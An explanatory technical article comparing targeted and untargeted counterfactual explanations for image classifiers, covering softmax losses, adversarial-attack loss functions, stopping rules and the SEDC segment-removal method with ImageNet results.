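# Untargeted counterfactual explanations for image classifiers

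## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a slightly changed version of an image that the classifier responds to differently. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "warplane" but gives it another label when part of the aircraft is blotted out. This shows that the "warplane" label depended on the missing part. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of models too large to read directly.

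A search for a counterfactual image is targeted if the user chooses the new class beforehand. In an untargeted search, the user only tries to lower the classifier's confidence in its current prediction, and any other class may replace it. Most of the recent methods for images are targeted.

A more familiar way to explain an image classifier is to rank the parts of the image by importance. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME, which greys out random patches of an image, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. The paper applied LIME to Google's Inception network and showed the supporting patches for each of the top three classes separately. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) argues that such a ranking doesn't show how much of the image has to change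 before the prediction changes. It also doesn't directly link the winning class to its rivals. A counterfactual always shows how much has to change, but how it links the winning class to its rivals depends on the target.

### From pixels to a prediction

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier is a function that turns this list into $K$ raw scores, one for each class it knows. These scores are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A further step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

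$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The predicted class, $c$, is the one with the highest probability, and that probability, $p_c$, is the classifier's confidence.

The warplane example comes from Vermeire and Martens, who removed segments from such a photograph until the label changed to "wing". Suppose a classifier with only three classes gives the photograph a logit of 3 for warplane, 1 for wing and 0 for airliner. The softmax probabilities are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. The confidence in "warplane" can therefore fall because its own logit falls or because another logit rises, and loss functions differ in which of the two they reward.

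### The closest image with a different output

The standard formulation comes from an article about data protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to give people a usable account of automated decisions without disclosing the model. Their opening example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such statements by computer they reversed the usual training procedure. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the input:

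$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The original input is $x$, the changed input is $x'$, the model's output is $f$ and the desired output is $y'$. The first term is a loss that shrinks as the output approaches $y'$. The second is a distance that grows as $x'$ moves away from $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance. In practice, the user solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Because this search can get stuck in a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

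The result depends heavily on the distance function $d$. One of the paper's tests used a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned "students" whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. Running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer answer fixed this. The same fix isn't available for photographs, because each pixel may take any value in its range, yet almost no combination of permitted values depicts anything.

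The formula contains a target, $y'$. The same article discusses DeepFool, an algorithm for fooling image classifiers, which looks for the smallest change to an image that moves it to any other class. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". Both targeted and untargeted searches were therefore present from the start, though the article gives an equation only for the targeted kind.

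### With a target and without one

The two searches differ in what counts as success. Write $C(x)$ for the class that the classifier assigns to $x$, and $t$ for a target class. Then

- a targeted search succeeds when $C(x') = t$;
- an untargeted search succeeds when $C(x') \neq c$.

*ComplAI* (2022) illustrates the second condition with a classifier of five plant species. If the classifier assigns a specimen to the third species, the counterfactual is the nearest specimen that it assigns to any of the other four. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) allows the target to be a set of classes, which makes both conditions cases of a single rule. A set with one member gives the targeted search, and the set of all classes except $c$ gives the untargeted one. Sets between these extremes suit a user who would accept, for example, any other aircraft but not a bird.

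The nearest untargeted counterfactual is therefore the nearest of all the targeted ones. If $d_t$ is the smallest distance at which the classifier outputs $t$, the smallest untargeted distance is the minimum of $d_t$ over every $t$ other than $c$. With an exact search, dropping the target never makes the necessary change larger, but the approximate searches that people run on images may return a larger change without a target than with one.

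A targeted counterfactual explains why the classifier predicts $c$ rather than $t$, whereas an untargeted one comes closer to explaining what keeps the prediction at $c$.

Philosophers have also studied this difference. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that requests for explanation are often contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than a particular other thing, which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not. A better answer to that question may be that India's government had stored too little food. People can also ask "why $E$ rather than not-$E$?", without a specific foil, but Lipton thinks this question is often too indeterminate to answer. A runner who won a race could have lost it in many ways, so we cannot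 say how things would have differed if he had lost. It helps to specify that he lost to a particular rival.

By this reasoning, untargeted search addresses a worse question than targeted search. The objection has some force, but less for classifiers than for events such as races and famines. Lipton's concern is that nothing selects among the many ways an event might have failed to happen. For a classifier, the distance function makes that selection, because the search is for the nearest image that the classifier would not label $c$.

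The remaining indeterminacy comes from the choice of distance and from ties. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give an example of a tie using a decision tree with two yes-or-no features and three classes. The tree puts one input in class 2. Flipping the first feature moves the input to class 1, and flipping the second moves it to class 3. Both changes take a single flip, so the untargeted question has two equally good answers. A user who asks for class 3 gets only the second flip.

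*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a closest-world explanation as a formula that covers every input $x'$ at the minimum distance with $C(x') \neq c$. According to the paper, enumerating these inputs takes a lot of computation and may be infeasible when the input space is infinite. Image methods typically return one edited image or a few. A single edited image proves that at least one nearby change alters the prediction, but not that similar changes would also alter it or that no equally small change leads to a third class. An untargeted result should therefore name the class it reached, such as "wing", because the user didn't specify that class in the search.

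### Why two-class tests cannot tell the searches apart

With two classes, the only class other than $c$ is the target $t$, so untargeted and targeted explanations have the same condition for success. Since $p_t = 1 - p_c$, an edit that lowers $p_c$ from 0.9 to 0.4 raises $p_t$ from 0.1 to 0.6, and the pixel change that lowers $p_c$ fastest also raises $p_t$ fastest. Two programs with different loss functions may still balance the output against the distance differently and stop at slightly different images, but the target doesn't cause that difference. Darwiche and Ji make the same point in logical terms, that targeted contrastive explanations reduce to the basic kind when the classifier has only two classes.

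Much of the evidence on counterfactual explanations comes from two-class tasks, where the only possible target is the opposite class. *CounterNet* (2021) observes that earlier work on counterfactuals, most of it not about images, had relied mainly on two-class evaluations. In image research, the usual examples are detecting smiles in faces and disease in scans. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues used both two-class and many-class tasks. For faces, they took the opposite class as the target. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they drew the target at random from the four classes nearest to the original in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings.

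A paper's definition of a counterfactual explanation doesn't reliably show what its experiments test. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses an untargeted definition, under which any image that changes the classification counts. It then applies this definition to images with two classes, tumour and no tumour. These results don't show how an untargeted search behaves when several classes could replace the original one.

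### Lower confidence and a changed prediction

The classifier's confidence in $c$ can fall without its prediction changing, and vice versa. Two bounds follow because the probabilities sum to 1.

If $p_c$ is below $1/K$, the prediction must have changed. The other $K-1$ classes then share more than $(K-1)/K$ between them, so at least one of them has more than $1/K$ and beats $c$. If $p_c$ is above $1/2$, the prediction cannot have changed, because all the other classes together have less than $1/2$. Between the bounds, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Here are some invented values for a classifier with four classes, where $1/K$ is 0.25:

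| Image | Warplane ($c$) | Wing | Airliner | Missile | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | warplane |
| Edit with $p_c$ above 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | warplane |
| Edit between the bounds, rest spread evenly | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | warplane |
| Edit between the bounds, rest concentrated | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | wing |
| Edit with $p_c$ below 1/4 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | wing |

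The two middle edits lower the confidence by the same amount, but only one of them changes the label. With a thousand classes, the uncertain range runs from 0.001 to 0.5, so a reported confidence of 0.2 or 0.05 is not enough to tell whether the label changed. With two classes, both bounds are 0.5, so there is no uncertain range.

The prediction can change even when the confidence in $c$ goes up. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.38 for warplane (the class $c$), 0.32 for wing, and 0.20 and 0.10 for the other two classes, and an edit changes them to 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. Warplane has gained a little, but wing has gained more and is now the predicted class. The edit meets the untargeted condition for success, yet a search that only pushes $p_c$ down would move away from it. An untargeted method therefore has to specify both what it minimises and when it stops.

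### Three requirements, and the adversarial example

Researchers commonly want a counterfactual image to have three properties, which *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes in the usual terms. Validity means that the edit changes the prediction as required. Proximity means that the edited image stays close to the original under a stated distance. Plausibility means that the edited image looks like a real image.

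Of the three, validity depends most directly on the target. The change from "warplane" to "wing" is valid in an untargeted search but not in a search for "airliner". Many recent definitions include a target class. Oueslati and colleagues first ask what minimal change would flip the prediction, but their formal definition requires a desired class. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a change "toward the desired class", and the method proposed in *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) needs a target class from the user.

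An image can be valid and very close to the original without explaining anything. In an adversarial example, a small perturbation with no visible meaning changes the classifier's prediction, though a person still sees the same warplane. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based searches for counterfactual images are prone to end in such examples. The formula does not prevent this, because it rewards only a new output and a small distance from the original.

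Plausibility is supposed to rule these cases out, but looking realistic is not enough, because an adversarial image looks as real as the photograph it came from. Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, which is hard to check. Oueslati and colleagues also ask that the modification itself be plausible to a person. This is more practical to test, because anyone can compare the two images side by side and try to say what changed.

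## Loss functions with and without a target class

The conditions for success, $C(x') = t$ and $C(x') \neq c$, can't serve as the loss in a search for a counterfactual image, because almost every small change to the pixels leaves the predicted class unchanged. A loss built from the logits or the probabilities changes slightly when a pixel changes, so the search can lower it step by step.

Most of these losses come from research on adversarial attacks. Experiments on attacks can show which losses are effective at changing the prediction, but not whether the resulting image explains anything. Attack papers also tend to use the true class of the image, whereas an explanation has to use the predicted class, $c$, which differs from the true class when the classifier is wrong.

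### How a loss moves the logits

The gradient of a loss with respect to the logits is a list of $K$ numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one logit rises. To lower the loss, the search moves in the opposite direction. For losses built from softmax probabilities, the gradients all follow from one rule:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_k & \text{if } j = k \\ -p_j & \text{if } j \neq k \end{cases}$$

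Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 4 for warplane, 2 for wing, 1 for airliner and 0 for missile. The probabilities are then 0.831, 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015. For this invented example, the table lists the direction in which each loss moves the four logits, with missile as the target for losses that need one.

| Loss to minimise | Warplane ($c$) | Wing | Airliner | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
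| $\log p_c$ | −0.169 | +0.112 | +0.041 | +0.015 |
| $-\log(1 - p_c)$ | −0.831 | +0.553 | +0.203 | +0.075 |
| $\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$ | −1 | +0.665 | +0.245 | +0.090 |
| $z_c$ minus the largest other logit | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| $-\log p_t$ | −0.831 | −0.112 | −0.041 | +0.985 |
| $(p_t - 1)^2$ | −0.025 | −0.003 | −0.001 | +0.030 |
| Largest other logit minus $z_t$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Each row adds up to zero, apart from rounding, because only the differences between logits matter.

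### Lowering the confidence in the predicted class

The most direct untargeted loss is $\log p_c$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used it in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* for their basic iterative method, which lowers the log-probability of the true class in many small steps. Gradient descent on this loss pushes the logit $z_c$ by $-(1 - p_c)$ and every other logit $z_j$ by $+p_j$. When the classifier is nearly certain of class $c$, $1 - p_c$ is close to zero, so the loss hardly moves any logit. As $p_c$ falls towards zero, the size of the push on $z_c$ approaches 1.

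A search with $\log p_c$ starts slowly and speeds up. Suppose that the search could change the logits directly and took one full gradient step at a time. In the example, the warplane logit would fall by 0.169 in the first step and then by 0.208, 0.266, 0.353 and 0.490. After the fifth step, "wing" would be the predicted class.

A search can instead maximise $\log(1 - p_c)$. Since $1 - p_c$ is the total probability of all the other classes, this treats "anything but warplane" as a single target. The gradient is $-p_c$ with respect to $z_c$ and $p_c\,p_j/(1 - p_c)$ with respect to every other logit $z_j$. It is large when $p_c$ is near one and shrinks as $p_c$ approaches zero, the reverse of the gradient of $\log p_c$. With only two classes, $1 - p_c$ equals $p_t$, so maximising $\log(1 - p_c)$ is the same as minimising the targeted loss $-\log p_t$.

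The log-odds, $\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$, combine the two. They move $z_c$ by $-1$ at every level of confidence and each other logit $z_j$ by $+p_j/(1 - p_c)$. These increases add up to 1 across the other classes. In the example, wing receives about two thirds of this total and missile 9%.

All three losses depend on the image only through $p_c$, and all decrease as $p_c$ decreases, so their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Each loss pushes up the other classes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so a search with any of them tends to favour the runner-up class without fixing it as the target.

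The difference in gradient length matters only for some searches. The basic iterative method uses only the gradient's sign and changes every pixel value by 1 per step on a scale from 0 to 255, so replacing $\log p_c$ with the log-odds would leave its steps unchanged, apart from rounding errors. The length matters if a search adds the loss to a distance penalty with a fixed weight, because it determines how strongly the loss counts against the penalty at each point.

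### The gap between two logits

Lowering the confidence in the original class $c$ does not always change the prediction. The margin, $z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j$, shows whether the prediction has changed, because it is positive while $c$ has the highest score and negative once another class does. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, give this margin as the untargeted form of the attack by Carlini and Wagner, who used a target class in all their own experiments.

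The margin loss lowers $z_c$ and raises the largest other logit at equal rates, regardless of the classifier's confidence. It does not act on the remaining logits. In the example, the search raises the logit for "wing" from the start, but "wing" is not a fixed target, so the search switches to "airliner" if that class's logit becomes larger.

The log-odds are a smoothed version of the margin. Written in logits, they equal

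$$z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

The logarithm of the sum is at least as large as the largest logit in it, and larger by at most $\log(K - 1)$. The margin therefore exceeds the log-odds by between 0 and $\log(K-1)$, which is about 6.9 for a thousand classes. In the example, the margin is 2 and the log-odds are 1.59. The difference can matter near the end of a search, because the log-odds can become negative before the prediction changes. If warplane has a probability of 0.40 and the other three classes have 0.20 each, the log-odds are −0.41, but the margin is still 0.69 and the prediction is still "warplane".

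### Aiming at a chosen class

The usual targeted loss is $-\log p_t$, the cross-entropy for the target class. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, give it as the standard example for counterfactual images. Its negative gradient is $1 - p_t$ for the target logit $z_t$ and $-p_j$ for every other logit $z_j$. The push on $z_t$ is close to its maximum of 1 at the start, when $p_t$ is close to zero, and fades as the classifier becomes certain of the target.

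This loss also lowers classes unrelated to the original prediction. With missile as the target, the direction for "wing" is −0.112, whereas every untargeted loss in the table raises "wing". Some of the visible changes in a targeted image may therefore remove signs of a third class. A user who wants to know why the classifier predicted warplane could mistake these changes for part of the explanation.

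The loss term in Wachter and colleagues' formula becomes the squared error $(p_t - 1)^2$ when the output is the target's probability and the desired value is 1. Its gradient is the gradient of $-\log p_t$ multiplied by $2p_t(1 - p_t)$. In the example this factor is 0.03, so the gradient is about 33 times smaller than that of $-\log p_t$. The factor approaches 0 when $p_t$ is near 1 and when $p_t$ is near 0, where a targeted search normally begins.

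The margin towards the target, $\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t$, moves only two logits at a time. In the example, it lowers "warplane" and raises "missile". If both moved freely, they would meet at a logit of 2, level with "wing", and the search would then also have to raise "missile" above "wing". An untargeted search doesn't need this extra step, because it succeeds as soon as any class overtakes $c$.

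If the target is the runner-up class, targeted and untargeted searches become similar. With wing as the target, $-\log p_t$ moves the logits by −0.831, +0.888, −0.041 and −0.015, which is close to the direction of the untargeted margin. Boreiko and colleagues chose targets this way for part of their evaluation, using the second most likely class according to several classifiers together. Their search was still targeted because the class stayed fixed once the search began.

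Kurakin and colleagues compared an untargeted loss, which lowers the true class's probability, with a targeted loss that raises the log-probability of the class the classifier considers least likely for the image. On ImageNet, they found that the untargeted loss can give "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. Shamsabadi and colleagues later ran both methods against a ResNet50 network on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, and sorted the thousand labels into eleven groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Both methods changed the label of every image, but the untargeted method moved only 40.5% of the images into a different group, compared with 96.9% for the least likely class. Staying within a group is a weakness in an attack, but less clearly so in an explanation, because someone may well want to know what separates one breed of sled dog from another.

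Some losses fall between the two kinds. Shamsabadi and colleagues' own loss adds up the positive logits of every label in the original group and subtracts the largest logit outside it. If warplane and wing formed a group in the four-class example, this loss would move the logits by −1, −1, +1 and 0. The search has to leave the group but may end in any class outside it. Combined with a network that imitates photo filters, this loss moved at least 99.9% of the images out of their original group.

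Another option is to run a targeted search for every class and keep the closest result, which requires no untargeted loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe untargeted attacks as a faster and often less accurate way of doing this. Using the logit margin, they tried every target on a network for handwritten digits. The closest target needed an average change of 1.94 in Euclidean distance, compared with 3.47 for a randomly chosen target and 6.03 for the most distant one. Trying every target is practical with ten digits, but for ImageNet they sampled 100 of the thousand classes to save time.

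### Why some losses stall on confident classifiers

Multiplying all the logits in the example by ten gives 40, 20, 10 and 0. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the classifier's confidence is now within about two billionths of 1. The gradient of $\log p_c$ with respect to the warplane logit falls from 0.169 to 0.000000002. Gradient descent on the margin still moves its two logits at rates of −1 and +1, and descent on the log-odds still lowers the warplane logit at a rate of 1.

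Rounding makes this worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, this confidence is stored as exactly 1, so $\log p_c$ becomes 0. A program that calculates $1 - p_c$ from the stored value also gets 0, and the logarithm of 0 is not finite. To use $\log(1 - p_c)$ or the log-odds safely, the program has to calculate them from the logits.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) calls this the "zero loss" phenomenon. The losses it warns about include 1 minus the cross-entropy for the true class, which equals $1 + \log p_c$ when the prediction is correct. The paper recommends losses on the logits because logits mostly vary linearly, while a loss on the softmax output can vary exponentially. With the untargeted logit margin, its attack succeeded on every image for two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

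The most systematic comparison is Carlini and Wagner's, which covers seven targeted losses. They ran each on 1,000 examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and minimised the distance plus a weight times the loss. For every example they tried 20 values of the weight, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. The success rates for four of the losses were as follows:

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
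|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 - p_t$, stopping at 0 | 86% | 55% | 24% |
| Largest other probability minus $p_t$, stopping at 0 | 80% | 44% | 18% |
| $-\log p_t$ plus a constant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest other logit minus $z_t$, stopping at 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The losses that failed are built directly from probabilities, and Carlini and Wagner attribute their failure to the fixed weight. At the original image, the gradient of $p_t$ is tiny, so the search moves only if the weight is enormous. For $0.5 - p_t$, the average weight was about a million. Once the image has changed slightly, the gradient grows exponentially, and the same weight makes the distance negligible in the search. The target's logit, by contrast, changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9, so one weight can suit the whole search.

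Carlini and Wagner also report that cross-entropy performed worst, but it is unclear which formula they tested. The sign in their printed formula would drive the target's probability down. They measured its average gradient as about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. This fits $\log p_c$, but not $-\log p_t$, whose gradient is largest at the start. The third loss in their table is also misprinted, because it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The most likely correction is $-\log(2p_t)$, which differs from $-\log p_t$ only by a constant. If that is right, targeted cross-entropy did nearly as well as the logit margin, with an average distance of 3.58 for a random target compared with 3.47.

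*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) says that Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy because its gradient vanishes. The softmax rule suggests that this problem mainly affects the untargeted loss. When $p_c$ is close to 1, the factor $1 - p_c$ makes the gradient of $\log p_c$ small, but $1 - p_t$ is large, so the gradient of the targeted loss $\log p_t$ does not vanish.

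When an untargeted search with $\log p_c$ finds nothing, the cause may be the loss rather than a stable prediction. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks from attack, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax during training. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, yet Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. If the network runs without the division after training, the softmax receives larger logits than it did in training, much like the logits of 40, 20, 10 and 0. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) describes a similar case with a digit classifier trained to keep a wide margin between classes. A standard one-step attack found adversarial examples for it only with the logit margin as the loss.

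Because of this sensitivity to scale, results with probability losses also depend on calibration. Boreiko and colleagues rescaled the logits of each classifier by a constant, which they chose on separate images so that confidence matched accuracy. This leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the probabilities and the gradients of every loss computed from them.

### When the search should stop

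The untargeted loss $\log p_c$ has no lower bound. Reducing $p_c$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as reducing $p_c$ from 0.5 to 0.05, although the prediction has usually changed long before $p_c$ reaches 0.01. Without a stopping rule, the search keeps altering the image after the prediction has changed. The same happens with the targeted loss $-\log p_t$, which cannot go below 0 but never reaches it.

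One rule is to stop when the label changes. Shamsabadi and colleagues also require the image to resemble the output of the chosen filter, and they end the search after 3,000 steps regardless. Another rule is to fix the amount of change beforehand. Kurakin and colleagues allow each pixel value to change by at most $\epsilon$ and choose the number of steps based on $\epsilon$, using 20 when $\epsilon$ is 16. They note that this does not guarantee a new prediction. Boreiko and colleagues likewise find the image with the highest $p_t$ within a fixed distance of the original. That image may differ from the original far more than is needed to change the prediction.

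A hinge builds the stopping rule into the loss. For the untargeted margin it gives

$$\max\Bigl(z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j,\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

The search lowers the margin until another class leads $c$ by $\kappa$, after which the loss stays at $-\kappa$ and its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner introduced $\kappa$ for the margin towards a target, to control how confident the classifier is in the new class, and set it to 0 in their main attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that images made with a $\kappa$ of 0 are fragile, because a slight change may restore the original prediction. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) used values of 0.01, 1 and infinity for targeted attacks. A lead of 0.01 makes the target 1% more probable than its closest rival, a lead of 1 makes it 2.7 times as probable, and with an infinite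 $\kappa$ the hinge never takes effect.

The same $\kappa$ guarantees less without a target. In a targeted search, $t$ must lead every other class by $\kappa$. In an untargeted search, some class must lead $c$ by $\kappa$, but it may barely lead the remaining classes. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 and the search ends with logits of 1 for "warplane", 2 for "wing", 1.99 for "airliner" and 0 for "missile". The loss has reached its minimum because "wing" leads "warplane" by 1. But "wing" has a probability of 0.401 and "airliner" 0.397, so a trivial change to the image could reverse their order. Before giving such an image as an example of a change from "warplane" to "wing", one should check the new class's lead over all the others.

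### From logits to pixels

A search cannot set the logits. It changes pixels, and the network turns the new pixels into new logits. The Jacobian, $J$, describes this link for small changes. It is a table with a row for each class and a column for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes with one pixel value. If a loss gives the logit direction $g$, the search changes the pixels in the direction $J^\top g$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the logits then change by about

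$$\Delta z \approx \eta\, J J^\top g$$

This is generally not a multiple of $g$. The table therefore shows the directions in which the loss would move the logits if they could vary freely, and the network may not allow movement in those directions.

An extreme case shows how far the two can differ. Suppose that only one pixel may change, and that darkening it by one unit lowers the warplane logit by 2 and the wing logit by 1, without affecting the other two. Improving the untargeted margin means raising the wing logit relative to the warplane logit, ideally by raising the first and lowering the second, but no change to this pixel does both. The search darkens the pixel anyway, because the warplane logit falls faster than the wing logit. After 1.5 units, the logits are 1 for "warplane", 0.5 for "wing", 1 for "airliner" and 0 for "missile". With any further darkening, the prediction becomes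 "airliner", whose logit never changed and which the loss did not favour at the start. A targeted search for "missile" would fail, since its logit always stays below that of "airliner".

Real photographs can be changed in many more ways, since the images in Shamsabadi and colleagues' experiments have about 150,000 pixel values each. But related classes share visual features, so a small edit may not raise one class's score while lowering another's. The class an untargeted search reaches therefore depends on the Jacobian as well as the loss. The gradients of $\log p_c$, $\log(1 - p_c)$ and the log-odds with respect to the logits are proportional, so their gradients with respect to the pixels are also proportional for any network.

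### The same choice in tabular data

The choice between targeting one class and accepting any other class also arises with tabular data, such as loan applications. For such data, *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) finds the nearest training example that the model correctly assigns to another class, then copies that example's feature values into the original input one at a time. At every step, it tries each remaining feature and keeps the copy with the highest reward, stopping when the prediction changes.

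An appendix adapts the reward to several classes. For "a specific class", the reward depends on the gap $p_t - \max_{i \neq t} p_i$, and for "any class" on the gap $\max_{i \neq c} p_i - p_c$. Both rewards are meant to increase the gap. The printed formula subtracts the new gap from the old one, which would reward shrinking it, so its sign appears to be reversed.

Suppose the original has the four probabilities from the example and the method has to choose between two copies:

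| | Warplane ($c$) | Wing | Airliner | Missile | Growth of the gap, any class | Growth of the gap, missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.015 | | |
| Copy A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.419 | 0.246 |
| Copy B | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.399 | 0.466 |

With the "any class" reward, the method keeps copy A, where "wing" comes closest to overtaking "warplane". With "missile" as the specific class, it keeps copy B. It would also keep copy B with a reward based on $\log p_c$ alone, because the classifier's confidence in "warplane" is lower for that copy, even though no class there is as close to overtaking "warplane" as "wing" is in copy A.

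The gap for a specific class is the same difference in probabilities that succeeded for only 44% of random targets in Carlini and Wagner's test. That weakness need not affect NICE, because NICE compares finished candidates and uses no gradient. It can rank two copies correctly even if their probabilities differ very little, as long as the computer doesn't round the difference away. In the "any class" version, a partial copy could fall into a third class and end the search there, even though all the copied values come from an example of one particular class. Brughmans and colleagues did not test either reward, since all 40 of their datasets have two classes.

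## Removing parts of the image until the prediction changes

NICE builds its counterfactual one feature at a time and needs no gradient. The same approach works for photographs if the features are larger than single pixels. Vermeire and Martens divide the image into segments, patches of similar colour that often match a recognisable part such as an ear or a wing. They look for a small set of segments whose removal changes the prediction. Their method, SEDC ("search for evidence counterfactual"), adapts an algorithm that explained document classifiers by removing words. It only runs the classifier on altered images, so it needs neither the weights nor the training data.

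### How SEDC searches

An image can't have missing pixels, so removing a segment means replacing it with a filler, such as a blurred copy or the average colour of the image. Write $x \setminus E$ for the image after replacing every segment in the set $E$. SEDC looks for a set with

$$C(x \setminus E) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad C(x \setminus E') = c \;\text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

The first condition is the usual one for an untargeted search. The second makes the set irreducible, which means that restoring any of its segments brings back the original prediction. The search goes as follows:

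1. Divide the image into segments.
2. Replace each segment on its own and classify each result. If the class changes, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the set that lowered the score of $c$ the most and try adding each of the remaining segments to it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the class changes. Smaller sets from earlier rounds stay available, so the search can go back to one of them, but it expands each set only once.
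5. If several sets change the class in the same round, keep the one with the largest drop in the score of $c$.

The change from "warplane" to "wing" comes from the preprint by Vermeire and Martens, where the removed parts were filled with an average colour. The journal version (2022) also explains a warplane, but it uses a blur as the filler, and blurring the body of the aircraft changes the prediction to "hummingbird". Neither class was a chosen target, and the filler may have affected which one resulted.

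The number of classifier runs grows with the number of segments in the answer. For a photograph of a chihuahua with 37 segments, a two-segment answer took at least 73 runs, 37 for the single segments and 36 for the pairs. A five-segment answer would have taken at least 175.

SEDC doesn't guarantee the second condition. An answer with two segments is always irreducible, because step 2 has already tried each segment alone. With three or more, the search can miss a smaller set. Suppose it starts with segment A, adds B, then adds C, and the class changes. It has tried A with every other segment, but it may never have tried B and C without A. When Vermeire and Martens checked the subsets for 1,000 images, they found a smaller answer for 195 of them, on average 39% smaller. An earlier check on 100 photographs of cats had found only two such cases. They treat the check as optional because it is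 slow. For an answer with 13 segments, it took almost eight minutes on a laptop.

### The same search with a target

SEDC-T, the targeted version, instead ranks the sets by the score of the target class $t$ minus the score of $c$, and stops only when the classifier outputs $t$. If removing a set changes the prediction to a third class, the search keeps adding segments to that set. The ranking ignores third classes, so a set can rank first even when a third class scores well above the target.

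In one photograph from the journal paper, the choice of target changes which parts are blurred. The classifier labels a man in dress uniform "military uniform". Without a target, SEDC blurs his name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck, and the label becomes "mask". With "suit" as the target, SEDC-T blurs the name tag, ribbons and buttons, but not the neck. With "bow tie" as the target, it blurs the ribbons and a button and keeps the bow tie. The bow tie supports both "military uniform" and "bow tie", so the untargeted search removed it, but the search targeting "bow tie" had to keep it.

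The two searches can also give similar results. For the chihuahua image, an untargeted search with average colour and a targeted search with blur both replaced segments near the nose, and both changed the prediction to "French bulldog". This was the runner-up class, and targeted and untargeted losses are similar when the target is the runner-up.

### Results on ImageNet photographs

Vermeire and Martens compared SEDC with three methods that rank segments by importance. Besides LIME, they used SHAP, which estimates each segment's average contribution to the score, and occlusion, which replaces one segment at a time and records how much the score drops. They ran each method ten times on 200 ImageNet photographs, with a MobileNet V2 classifier.

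| | SEDC | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments that recur in all ten runs | 100% | 61.13% | 53.01% | 100% |
| Mean time per image | 6.57 s | 27.38 s | 33.45 s | 1.85 s |
| Removal changes the class | 100% | 29.10% | 44.75% | 35.50% |
| The same, for answers with several segments | 100% | 25.67% | 34.49% | 15.75% |

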